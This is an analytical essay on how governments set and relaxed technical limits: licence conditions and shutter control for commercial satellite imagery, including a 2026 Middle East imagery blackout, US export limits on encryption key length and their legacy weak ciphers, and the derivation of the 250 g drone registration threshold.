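1. NOAA tells Defense and State about the new system, and they have 21 days to ask for temporary conditions.
2. Commerce has to aim for the least restrictive condition that will work. It considers whether the risk is "specific and compelling", whether the condition would be effective against it, and whether the government or the company could deal with it in some other way. On these points it must accept the judgement of Defense or State as final.
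3. A condition lasts for up to one year. The clock starts when officials first get real data good enough to judge the system by, whether from the company or from another source.
4. Defense or State can ask for an extension of up to a year, and then for one more. Each time, the department must show that the considerations in step 2 still justify the limit.
5. After three years the condition lapses unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State asks for it to continue. The secretary can't delegate that request.

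Under the old system, a limit stayed until someone campaigned successfully to remove it, but now a limit on a radar setting, for example, expires unless a cabinet member personally asks to keep it. Clinton's yearly review of Selective Availability worked in much the same way.

Starting the one-year period at the first real data is also a good idea. Officials write the limit before launch, when they have only a specification, and this gives them a full year to look at actual pictures.

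The rule still leaves the Defense Department some discretion. The department makes the final decision on whether a risk exists, and a determined secretary could renew a limit every year indefinitely.

### The first expiry

According to Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing*, 23 companies held Tier 3 licences in the first quarter of 2023. The first set of temporary conditions reached three years on 19 July 2023. No secretary acted to keep them, and NOAA removed 39 conditions from its Tier 3 licences.

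The biggest change was to radar. The 2020 conditions had limited the sharpness of radar images sold to anyone but the US government. The Defense Department had insisted on this because it feared that foreign governments would learn secrets about military bases. NOAA dropped all the conditions on X-band radar, the type that companies such as Umbra operate. It also dropped some conditions on photographing objects in space and on returning quickly to the same target. Geographic restrictions on certain kinds of imaging now covered only 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. NOAA didn't publish a full list of the changes because each company had its own conditions.

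Umbra had been able to sell its most detailed radar data, the measurements from which software builds a picture, to other customers only down to 25 cm. Its satellites could reach about 16 cm, and within weeks of the expiry it was offering images that sharp, with almost two and a half times as many pixels for the same area. Todd Master, its chief operating officer, told Breaking Defense that the limit had also been a nuisance to comply with. Radar resolution changes with the angle between satellite and target, so some images accidentally came out slightly sharper than 25 cm. Umbra had to keep those separate and couldn't sell them to analysts.

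A Commerce official presented the expiry as a sign that the process was healthy. The expiry is evidence that the process works as designed, but weaker evidence that the limits were unnecessary. The Pentagon never publicly explained in any detail why it imposed the limits or why it let them expire.

### What a licence can't reach

The licence applies to "U.S. persons" and anyone who operates a satellite from the United States. An American citizen can't escape it by moving the control room to another country, but a foreign company based abroad is exempt. There is little evidence that companies leave for this reason. Common Space, a nonprofit that wants its own satellite for journalists and aid workers, will need to find a jurisdiction outside US control, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), though it is worried about censorship rather than resolution. Customers can leave more easily, and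 Vedda expected them to do so if they blamed American rules for worse pictures or late delivery.

The rule also measures sharpness in "unenhanced data", meaning an instrument's output before anyone has drawn conclusions from it or combined it with other data. A list of the aircraft parked at an air base falls outside that definition, even if the company made it from a picture it couldn't sell. Many customers would rather have the list than the picture. A sharper picture that software makes by merging several coarse ones also falls outside the definition. The Israel clause covers derived products, which shows that the drafters knew how to close the gap.

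### The case for keeping limits

The security worry is reasonable. Someone planning a missile strike wants to know which building holds the radar, whether the last strike hit it, and where the aircraft are today. Commercial satellite images can show all of this, and sharper images make it easier to tell which building holds the radar.

Foreign availability only partly weakens this argument, because cutting off the American supply could still hinder an enemy that has substitutes. A foreign satellite may take equally sharp images but pass overhead far less often. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, operates more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day, a frequency that CJR calls unparalleled among commercial operators. An adversary that has to ask a friendly government for pictures may also have to wait, pay more, or reveal what it is planning to attack.

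But most of that argument is about frequent, recent pictures of a particular place. A limit on GSD is poorly targeted, because it also blurs a year-old picture of a forest in Brazil.

### Shutter control

The government has a more precise tool. It can order a company to stop taking or selling pictures of a given area for a given time. People in the industry call this shutter control, and the rule calls it a limited-operations directive. Only the Secretary of Defense can decide that national security requires one, and only the Secretary of State can decide that foreign policy does. They can't delegate the decision, and they must describe the interest at risk. Commerce must then notify the companies immediately, even if it disagrees and intends to appeal.

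Under their memorandum, the departments are to limit any order restricting images to "the smallest area" and "the shortest period necessary", and to consider milder measures first, such as delaying pictures or reducing their quality. Tier 1 licences do not require holders to obey these orders, so the formal power to restrict images shrinks as foreign suppliers improve.

CJR reports that the government has never formally used shutter control, its power to restrict commercial satellite imaging. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution, so the Pentagon was able to keep its images from others by buying all of its available capacity. KeepTrack, a site about satellites, notes that this left no order for anyone to challenge in court. Reporters Without Borders called the purchase "disguised censorship".

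### The Middle East in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. Within days, news organisations used commercial satellite images to show damage to those bases that the Pentagon had not disclosed, and to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, killing 175 people.

Planet began delaying the release of its images on 6 March, at first by four days. Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* on 10 March that the delay was now two weeks. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied forces and civilians. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that on 4 April Planet began withholding the images indefinitely,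 including everything it had collected since 9 March. It would make case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. The restricted area included all of Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

Planet told customers by email that the request came from "the U.S. government" and had gone to all imagery providers. No agency has admitted making it. The Pentagon told Shakil that it doesn't comment on intelligence matters, and CJR got no answer from eight other offices, from the National Security Council to NOAA. Vantor, the other large American supplier, said that nobody in the government had contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy.

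The government apparently relied on no formal authority. Planet wrote in its email that the government had asked companies to withhold pictures "voluntarily", and no limited-operations directive is publicly known. The government didn't need one because it is these companies' largest customer, as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) points out, and defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. A formal order would have required a cabinet secretary to take personal responsibility, name the interest at risk and keep the area and the period as small as possible. The informal request avoided these requirements and led to a blackout over a whole region with no end date.

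Planet withheld the pictures for nearly four months. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that the company had restored access, including to pictures archived during the blackout. The restoration was only partial. In October the reseller Apollo Mapping, in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, still told customers there were zones where it couldn't deliver sharp pictures, though it said these had shrunk a lot in recent weeks. According to a November *New York Times* opinion piece, summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), the restrictions had spread to Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces were not officially stationed.

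The blackout probably did not hinder Iran much. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, though Iran could have bought them through intermediaries. Iran also had other sources. It published its own satellite pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes, and *Washington Post* reporters who checked them against older Planet images concluded that they were genuine. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, published imagery and analysis of American force movements, according to the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting*. The United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms in May for supplying Iran with imagery. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russia had helped too. Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, said that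 Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places once the American companies stopped. Vedda had warned in 2017 that shutter control would fail if it applied only to American satellites.

Journalists and aid organisations were harmed more. Some bought images from Airbus in Europe, and others used the European Copernicus satellites, whose free images are far too coarse to identify a damaged building or the weapon that hit it.

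A two-week delay on commercial pictures was already in place when the government asked for an indefinite one, and nobody in the government has publicly explained why two weeks was too short. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, supported keeping the pictures from an enemy's targeting staff but thought two weeks was enough. He guessed that embarrassment explained the request for a longer delay. Two weeks does seem long enough for anything that moves. It is less clear for buildings, because a month-old picture can still show which ones a strike missed.

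The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. The government would then control these companies through their contracts as well as their licences, but the limits of the 2020 rule, with its tiers and expiry dates, apply only to licences.

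## Why did the limit on exported encryption keys fail?

From 1992, the United States limited the strength of the encryption that companies could easily export. It set the limit at 40-bit keys, raised it to 56 bits, and abandoned it for most products in January 2000. Encryption software is harder to control than imaging satellites, because it can leave a country on a disk or down a telephone line, while a satellite needs a rocket launch that governments will notice. No key length was both long enough to protect customers and short enough for American intelligence to break in bulk, and the internet gave millions of people a reason to want protection. The limit did delay strong encryption for some years, which was much of what officials wanted, but it also left weak settings in browsers, phones and radios that researchers were still finding in the 2020s.

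### What a key length measures

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, and the receiver uses the same key to unscramble it. Anyone who intercepts the message can try one key after another until readable text comes out, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. If the cipher (the scrambling procedure) is well designed, there is no quicker way in, so security depends on how many keys there are. A key of *n* bits is a row of *n* ones and zeros, which gives 2<sup>n</sup> possible keys. On average a searcher finds the right one about halfway through:

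average search time = 2<sup>n</sup> ÷ (2 × keys tested per second)

There are 2<sup>40</sup> possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified information, uses 56-bit keys. The 16 extra bits multiply the number of keys by 2<sup>16</sup>, so searching them all takes 65,536 times as long.

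Officials could easily check a product's key length. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the test. The State Department sent a company some sample data and a random key, the company encrypted the data with its product, and officials compared the result with the correct answer.

Key length is a poor guide to who will use a product, or for what. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare the export limit to classifying guns by calibre. That works for guns because hunters don't need artillery, but a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

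Another reason the limit failed is that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit one, as Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. Some buyers of satellite pictures accept a coarser image because it is cheaper, but nobody had a similar reason to choose a short key.

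### Where 40 bits came from

American law treated encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the requests and routinely denied them, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Representative Mel Levine then introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program, and the NSA agreed to a compromise. The Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association made the deal on 17 July 1992. Mass-market programs could get quick approval if they used either of two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with keys of at most 40 bits. Software companies could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser rules.

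The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. The detailed conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter, and officials could change them without asking for public comment.

One of those 1992 conditions limited public keys to 512 bits. Browsers and websites use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key over an open line. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to be equally strong, because mathematicians know shortcuts for attacking them. The 512-bit limit caused more lasting trouble than the 40-bit limit on secret keys.

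The government wanted to keep intercepting foreign messages in bulk. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to test whether a message is worth recording. Encryption marks a message as interesting if few others are encrypted, but if many are, even weak encryption overwhelms the equipment, which can't stop to search for a key each time. The 40-bit limit therefore troubled the NSA as well as its opponents.

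Diffie and Landau also say that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which looks too fast. The French researcher who broke one in 1995 needed eight days on a network he compared to about 80 Pentium PCs, which suggests that a single PC of that year would have taken around 21 months.

The limit mainly affected software that anyone could buy. Officials cared much less about key length when they knew the customer. Products for banking could use encryption of any strength, and American companies could usually get licences for stronger encryption to protect their own foreign offices.

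### Breaking the keys in public

In July 1995 a programmer named Hal Finney challenged people on the internet to decrypt an order to Netscape's online shop, which the export version of the company's browser had encrypted. Damien Doligez, a doctoral student at the French research institute INRIA, found the key in eight days by running a search on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three institutions. The United States also restricted exports of fast computers, but this search needed only ordinary ones that students already used.

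Doligez explained in an online *press conf* that the search could have taken at most 15 days. Testing all 1.1 trillion keys in that time requires a speed of about 850,000 keys per second. At that speed, an average search for a 56-bit key would have taken around 1,350 years.

Accounts of this break differ. Blaze and colleagues credit two graduate students at one school. Trei (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, remembers a three-week search by members of the "cypherpunks" mailing list using about 300 PCs, but he was writing 19 years later and may have been thinking of a different search. The records from 1995 support Doligez's version. Finney (1995), in *SSL challenge -- broken !*, confirmed Doligez's answer and noted that a group coordinated by Adam Back had found the key at about the same time. Another searcher, Eric Young, had started halfway through the keys and worked upwards, but the right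 one was just below his starting point.

Netscape put the cost of the computing time at about $10,000 and argued that thieves had cheaper ways to get credit card numbers, according to Newsbytes (1995). Blaze and colleagues say the search cost nothing because it used idle machines. Both can be right, because the first figure is the market value of the computing time and the second is what the searchers paid. Netscape's argument was reasonable for a single shopper's order, but it depended on computing time staying expensive.

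The cost of breaking a 40-bit key fell within months. An undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke the same challenge in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested 830,000 keys per second. The National Research Council dates this to January 1996, but *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?* (Weinstein, 1995) discussed a magazine report of it in December 1995. The computer's maker put the cost at $584 per key. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 card with a programmable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, for eight cents.

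The last two figures assume that the owner runs the machine continuously for three years and spreads its purchase price over all the keys it finds. That assumption fits a criminal business or an intelligence agency better than someone with one message to read, though almost anyone could afford a $400 card.

DES lasted a little longer. RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking its 56-bit keys, and in 1997 volunteers won the first one after spending several months trying keys on computers linked over the internet. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke another key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys per second. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers, broke another key in just over 22 hours.

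| Searcher | Keys per second | Average time for 40 bits | Average time for 56 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doligez's network, 1995 | 850,000 | 7.5 days | 1,350 years |
| $10,000 of programmable chips, 1995 (estimate by Blaze and colleagues) | 750 million | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | 90 billion | 6 seconds | 4.6 days |

### How long a key should have been

Blaze and colleagues recommended at least 75 bits for protection against the best-funded attackers of the day, and at least 90 bits for new systems. The difference comes from Moore's law, the observation that the computing power available for a given price doubles about every 18 months. Each doubling cancels out one bit of key:

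extra bits needed = years of protection ÷ 1.5

Twenty years of protection therefore takes about 13.3 extra bits, which they rounded up to 14. Adding 14 to 75 gives 89 bits, or roughly 90.

By the same rule, a 40-bit key from 1992 would have had to grow to about 45 bits by the end of 1999 to stay as secure. Because the limit stayed at 40 bits for more than four years, exported products became weaker each year, even though nobody had tightened the limit. A regulator who bases a limit on what attackers can do has to keep revising it, but nobody was required to revise this one.

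IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) notes that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired the seven experts for this study. The group's members wanted looser export rules, so they stood to benefit if the experts recommended a long key. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and EFF's machine later tested one of the estimates. The experts had thought that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. EFF's machine cost a little less and would have averaged about 111 hours. The experts had therefore overestimated the speed of the attack by a factor of 37, equivalent to about five bits of key length, which is too little to have made a 40-bit key secure.

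Their figures also show why no compromise on key length could last. With $300 million of custom chips, an intelligence agency could break a 40-bit key in 0.0002 seconds, a 56-bit key in 12 seconds and a 75-bit key in around 70 days. A 56-bit key therefore took too long to break for equipment that had to sort messages in a fraction of a second, but it was still too short to protect a company from a determined rival.

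### Ways round the limit

Netscape made two editions of its browser. The download edition had 40-bit keys, because foreigners could download it too, and the boxed edition sold in American shops had keys of up to 128 bits. The National Research Council found that far more Americans used the download edition, because it was more convenient. The export rule had therefore weakened encryption within the United States, even though American law set no limit on it there. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this effect as deliberate, since the administration knew that most companies didn't want to pay for two versions.

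The split did not keep the strong edition in the country. People copied it to servers in Europe, according to Packt, a technical publisher. Others wrote software that switched on the 128-bit encryption already present in the 40-bit edition. Those who followed the rules got weaker encryption. Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* warned customers that when an office with the strong edition exchanged encrypted mail with one that had the export edition, both had to use the shorter key.

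Lotus, the maker of the office program Notes, negotiated a stranger arrangement. Kaufman, in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, presents the scheme that went on sale in January 1996:

1. The export edition encrypted a message with a 64-bit key.
2. It then encrypted 24 of those 64 bits with a public key belonging to the NSA, and attached the result to the message.
3. The NSA could recover the 24 bits with its matching private key, which left it 2<sup>40</sup> keys to search.
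4. Everyone else had to search all 2<sup>64</sup>, almost 17 million times as many.

The scheme thus gave foreign customers more protection against criminals but not against the United States. They also had to trust the NSA to guard its private key, because a thief who got it could have attacked every exported copy as if it used 40-bit keys. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said the company had been "desperate enough" to accept a short-term fix (IEEE, *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government*, 1996). Lotus had announced the scheme openly, but it still caused trouble later with the Swedish government.

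Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP used much longer keys than the export rules permitted. He released it for use in the United States, someone posted it on the internet, and foreigners downloaded it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code (the program as its author writes it) as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, presumably because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing.

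When an engineer named Phil Karn asked about exporting a cryptography textbook, the State Department allowed the book but not a floppy disk containing the same source code. Cryptographers mocked the decision by asking whether the government thought terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council partly defended the decision on the grounds that typing in a long program takes effort and introduces mistakes. The NSA was also less worried about two foreign copies of a good program than about 20 million. A limit that only makes copying inconvenient can keep a product away from most people, even if it doesn't stop a determined enemy.

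The Council also described a legal way to avoid the rule. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign company, which would add the encryption and resell it. The government responded by extending controls to programs without encryption if they had a "socket" where a customer could plug some in. One company told the Council that it had become reluctant to build its software in separate modules, normally good engineering practice, because it feared an internal connection would count as a socket.

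It was also unclear what counted as an export. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that someone could post encryption software on an American server if the name of its folder changed every few minutes. A public notice would also have to give the current name and say that the software was for Americans and Canadians only, but anyone abroad could read the notice too.

### Trading longer keys for a spare key

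Since no key length suited both sides, the Clinton administration tried to replace the limit on length with government access to the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key while government agencies kept a copy of the key, but few people wanted one. In 1995 officials offered to let companies export 64-bit software if an approved third party held the keys. They called this key escrow, then renamed it key recovery because the first name had acquired a bad reputation.

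The government's next offer, a rule in the Federal Register (1996), let companies export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they made satisfactory commitments to build or market products with key recovery. Trei remembers the government raising the limit to 56 bits within a few months of the 1995 break. Bao (2014) corrected him in *On 40-bit encryption*, explaining that the government first promoted key recovery and only later allowed unconditional 56-bit exports.

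*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that a group of cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, concluded that key recovery would make systems less secure, more expensive and harder to use. A store of everyone's keys is also an obvious target for thieves. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a product whose keys American officials could obtain. The European Commission rejected the American proposals in 1997.

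In June 1997 the government let Netscape and Microsoft sell 128-bit software to banks for financial transactions, according to O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography*. In September 1998 it announced that companies could export 56-bit products without any key-recovery plan. After a single technical review, companies could sell these products to all users everywhere except seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. EFF had broken a 56-bit key two months before the announcement. Customers by then wanted 128 bits, and Diffie and Landau call the concession "too little, too late."

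American diplomats had one late success in December 1998, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt mass-market encryption from their common export list only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. This implied that countries with no controls, such as Denmark, should start restricting anything stronger. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies, and European governments lost interest in helping.

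On 16 September 1999 the White House announced it would give up the limit, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, which officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still required review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. In July 2000, after the European Union had freed trade among its members and close partners, the United States dropped the licence requirement for those countries.

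### Why the government gave way

Congress probably determined the timing. A bill to free encryption exports had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote when the White House made its announcement. Kehl and colleagues count 258 sponsors, a majority of the House but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto, so President Clinton could have blocked the bill. But Vice President Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By changing the rules itself, the administration also kept the power to change them again.

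Some people give most of the credit to Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who sued for the right to publish an encryption program online without a licence. Bernstein argued that source code is speech, and won in a district court and again before a federal appeals court. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government issued its new rules and persuaded the court that the dispute was over. The case explains the lenient treatment of source code quite well, but it explains less about finished commercial products, which made up most of the market and which Bernstein had not sued over.

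Companies complained most about lost sales, which nobody could measure. Customers who pick a foreign supplier rarely explain why, and some never invite an American company to bid. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and said only that it was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. A 1998 study forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, and lobbyists quoted it confidently despite the wide range.

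The evidence that foreign companies could supply good encryption grew stronger over time. By March 1996 one company's survey listed 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The Council read the brochures for some of the foreign products and was unimpressed. One British product, according to its manual, allowed keys of a single character. More importantly, hardly any foreign company sold a word processor or an email system with good encryption built in, and most people use whatever comes with the program. In June 1999 a George Washington University report counted more than 500 foreign companies offering encryption products, in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products about as good as American ones.

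The public breaks taught experts almost nothing. Doligez wrote that the technical implications were "almost zero", since specialists already knew that such a search was possible. But the breaks gave everyone else a simple fact to repeat. Trei, who took part in the challenges, thinks the breaks mattered because engineers could show them to their managers, and companies could show them to the government. According to Doligez's *press conf*, Finney expected the 1995 break to help Microsoft and others argue for 56-bit exports. On their own, the breaks were a reason to raise the limit, not to abolish it. The government abolished it because any limit high enough to satisfy customers was useless to the NSA.

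### The value of delay

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did, but that export controls would slow the process. By that standard the limit partly succeeded. American companies made more than half of the world's information-technology sales, so the limit weakened the products most people used. The Council agreed that the controls had done a good deal to slow the spread of encryption.

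It is hard to say how much the export limit achieved. Few people used encryption in the United States either, where the law allowed any strength, so many foreigners might not have used it even without the limit. But the export rule also reduced the supply of encryption in the United States, so the comparison is imperfect. The governments that most interested the NSA built their own ciphers, which the limit couldn't affect.

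The delay also harmed people, because while the NSA could read ordinary foreign messages more easily, criminals and other governments could too. The Council's panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Diffie and Landau point out in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA itself eventually approved the 2000 rules. When a senator proposed new controls after the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration did not support him.

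### Weak keys that outlived the rule

Selective Availability stopped affecting GPS users within minutes of the order to end it. Weak encryption, however, stayed in products long after 2000, because programmers had built it into software that other programs had to communicate with.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which used the old 512-bit limit on public keys. It worked like this:

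1. A browser asked a website for a secure connection with strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network intercepted the request and changed it to ask for the export version.
3. The website's server, which still supported that version, replied with a 512-bit public key.
4. A fault in the browser made it accept the weak key, although it had never asked for one.
5. The attacker broke the key in a matter of hours. Many servers reused the same one for long periods, so the attacker could then read passwords and other data from later connections.

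Kehl and colleagues report that the fault affected Android and Apple devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. In May 2015 researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on a key. Kehl and colleagues blame both on the decision to make separate domestic and export versions. That is mostly fair, since the weak mode would not have existed otherwise, but software makers had also had 15 years to remove it.

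European engineers weakened mobile phone and radio standards for export in the same period. The GSM mobile standard included A5/2, a weaker cipher for countries that could not have the main one, and researchers broke it in 1999. In 2021 cryptographers showed that GEA-1, a cipher for early mobile internet connections, had a 64-bit key but only 40 bits of real strength, and that recent phones still supported it. In 2023 the Dutch company Midnight Blue found that TEA1, a cipher in the TETRA radios that some police forces and utilities use, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion keys, which EFF's 1998 machine could have searched in a twentieth of a second if its chips had been built for that cipher.

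GEA-1 and TEA1 did more harm than ciphers with openly short keys would have. Netscape's customers could find out that the export browser used 40-bit keys and decide what to trust it with. The designers of GEA-1 and TEA1 kept the ciphers secret, so a police force that bought radios with 80-bit keys had no easy way to discover that the encryption was much weaker than the key length suggested.

### The numbers that remain

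The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list and the American and European lists based on it still use the 56-bit figure. They cover products that keep data confidential with a secret key of more than 56 bits, or with a public key of more than 512 bits (112 for a newer type based on elliptic curves). Ordinary browsers and phones now use secret keys of 128 or 256 bits, so the threshold covers almost all encryption products, and exemptions for mass-market products then exclude most of them.

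The limit on key length has become a trigger threshold. In 2002 an American company still had to submit a mass-market product for review if its keys were longer than 64 bits, according to the Federal Register (2002). Companies can now classify most such products themselves. An exporter whose product uses keys longer than 56 bits has to work out which exemption applies and meet its conditions, but needs a licence mainly for embargoed countries and some sales to foreign governments.

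## How were drone limits chosen, and have they held?

Governments limit drones by weight, height, speed, and how far they can carry a load. Weight mostly works as a trigger threshold, so owners of drones above a set weight have to register or pass a test. Height and speed limits apply to the pilot in the United States, while European law also makes manufacturers build some of them into the drone. Range and payload limits apply to exports, and in 1987 a group of states agreed to refuse nearly all sales of missiles and drones that exceed them. Unlike the limits on GPS, satellite images and encryption, the weight thresholds have spread, and some have tightened. But the United States has loosened its export limit twice, and people who build their own drones escape most of these rules.

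### Where 250 grams came from

In late 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that owners of small drones should register. It gave a task force of 25 organisations, including Walmart, the airline pilots' union and the Chinese drone maker DJI, less than 30 days to recommend how. The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) proposed exempting any drone that weighs 250 g or less with everything it carries. The task force derived the figure from the harm a falling drone could do to someone on the ground:

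1. It chose an injury energy. An object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 per cent chance of killing a person it hits on the head, according to a 2012 paper from the research organisation MITRE.
2. It estimated how fast a drone falls. A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight, or *mg* = ½*ρSC*<sub>d</sub>*v*². The task force assumed an air density *ρ* of 1.225 kg per cubic metre, a drone 10 cm by 20 cm (an area *S* of 0.02 square metres) and a drag coefficient *C*<sub>d</sub> of 0.3. It arrived at a speed of 25 metres per second.
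3. It solved for the mass. Kinetic energy is *E* = ½*mv*², so *m* = 2*E* ÷ *v*². With 80 joules and 25 metres per second, that gives 0.256 kg, or about 250 g.

The falling speed itself depends on the mass, so both equations have to hold at once. Combining them gives

*E* = *m*²*g* ÷ (*ρSC*<sub>d</sub>)

For a given size and shape, the energy therefore rises with the square of the mass, so a drone twice as heavy hits with four times the energy. Setting *E* to 80 joules gives a mass of 245 g, which confirms the task force's arithmetic.

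The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone:

deaths per flight hour = drone's area × people per square metre × share of them outdoors × chance that a hit is fatal ÷ hours between failures

The task force assumed a crowded city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), a fifth of them outdoors, and one failure every 100 hours. The result is 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or less than one death in 20 million flight hours. It put the acceptable risk for commercial air transport at about 10<sup>−9</sup> and the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at about 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The task force judged the drone's risk, which lies between the two, to be reasonable.

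Much heavier drones would also have passed this second test, because even if every hit were fatal, the risk would rise only to 1.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, still about 300 times lower than in general aviation. The task force gave no risk figures for other weights, as Lawfare noted. The 250 g threshold depends almost entirely on the choice of 80 joules and the assumptions about the fall.

The task force also left out collisions with aircraft, because nobody had data on them. Some members thought 250 g would force people to register toys, and others wanted no exemption for any drone. They all agreed that the figure was for registration only and that the FAA should not use it to restrict flights unless safety required it.

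### The war study behind the injury figure

Two DJI employees, Stockwell and Schulman, made the most detailed criticism in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2016). DJI sold drones and would have benefited from a higher threshold, but most of their arithmetic is easy to check. They pointed out that the assumed drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a sports car, while a quadcopter falling with four propellers sticking out is probably closer to 1. They then changed the other assumptions one at a time.

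| Assumptions | Threshold weight |
|---|---|
| Task force's own | 250 g |
| Drag coefficient of 1 | 450 g |
| Also an area of 0.03 square metres, for a larger drone | 550 g |
| Also only a third of the energy passing to the person | 1.1 kg |
| Also an injury energy of 200 joules and a larger drone again | 2.2 kg |

The formula gives 950 g for the fourth row if the area stays at 0.03 square metres, so that row also seems to be based on a slightly larger drone. The one-third figure came from preliminary research, which suggested that a drone tends to rotate when it hits someone and so keeps much of its energy.

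Stockwell and Schulman also traced the 80-joule figure to its source. MITRE had taken its graph from a 2010 British report on accidental explosions. That report relied on a 2007 American report on explosives, which relied on a 2000 manual for missile ranges. The manual's data came from a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war. The study's researchers worked mostly from experiments with objects lighter than 10 grams and extrapolated to objects of up to 50 kg. They also assumed that the war had destroyed the hospitals, so they counted 10 per cent of superficial wounds as fatal.

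Stockwell and Schulman compared the graph with American records of injuries from police bean-bag rounds and similar projectiles. The graph predicts that these would kill 80 to 95 per cent of the people they hit, but the records show 8 deaths and 782 injuries. This is limited evidence against the task force's 30 per cent, because that figure applied to blows to the head, where police generally avoid aiming. A better reason to doubt the figure is that nobody who produced the graph or passed it on had tested it on anything like a drone.

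### The number spreads

The FAA adopted 250 g as the threshold for registration and later used it for flights over people, although the task force had asked it not to. The later rule, which Rupprecht reproduces, lets a pilot fly over people with a drone of 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less if it has no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. Stockwell and Schulman found the same weight in proposals from the European Union, Canada and Russia within about a year of the task force's report. They believed no aviation rule anywhere had used that weight before.

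The European Union sorts drones into classes, and the lighter classes may fly closer to people. The rules published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, set these limits for the main ones:

| Class | Weight | Top speed in level flight | Height above take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | 19 m/s (68 km/h) | 120 m |
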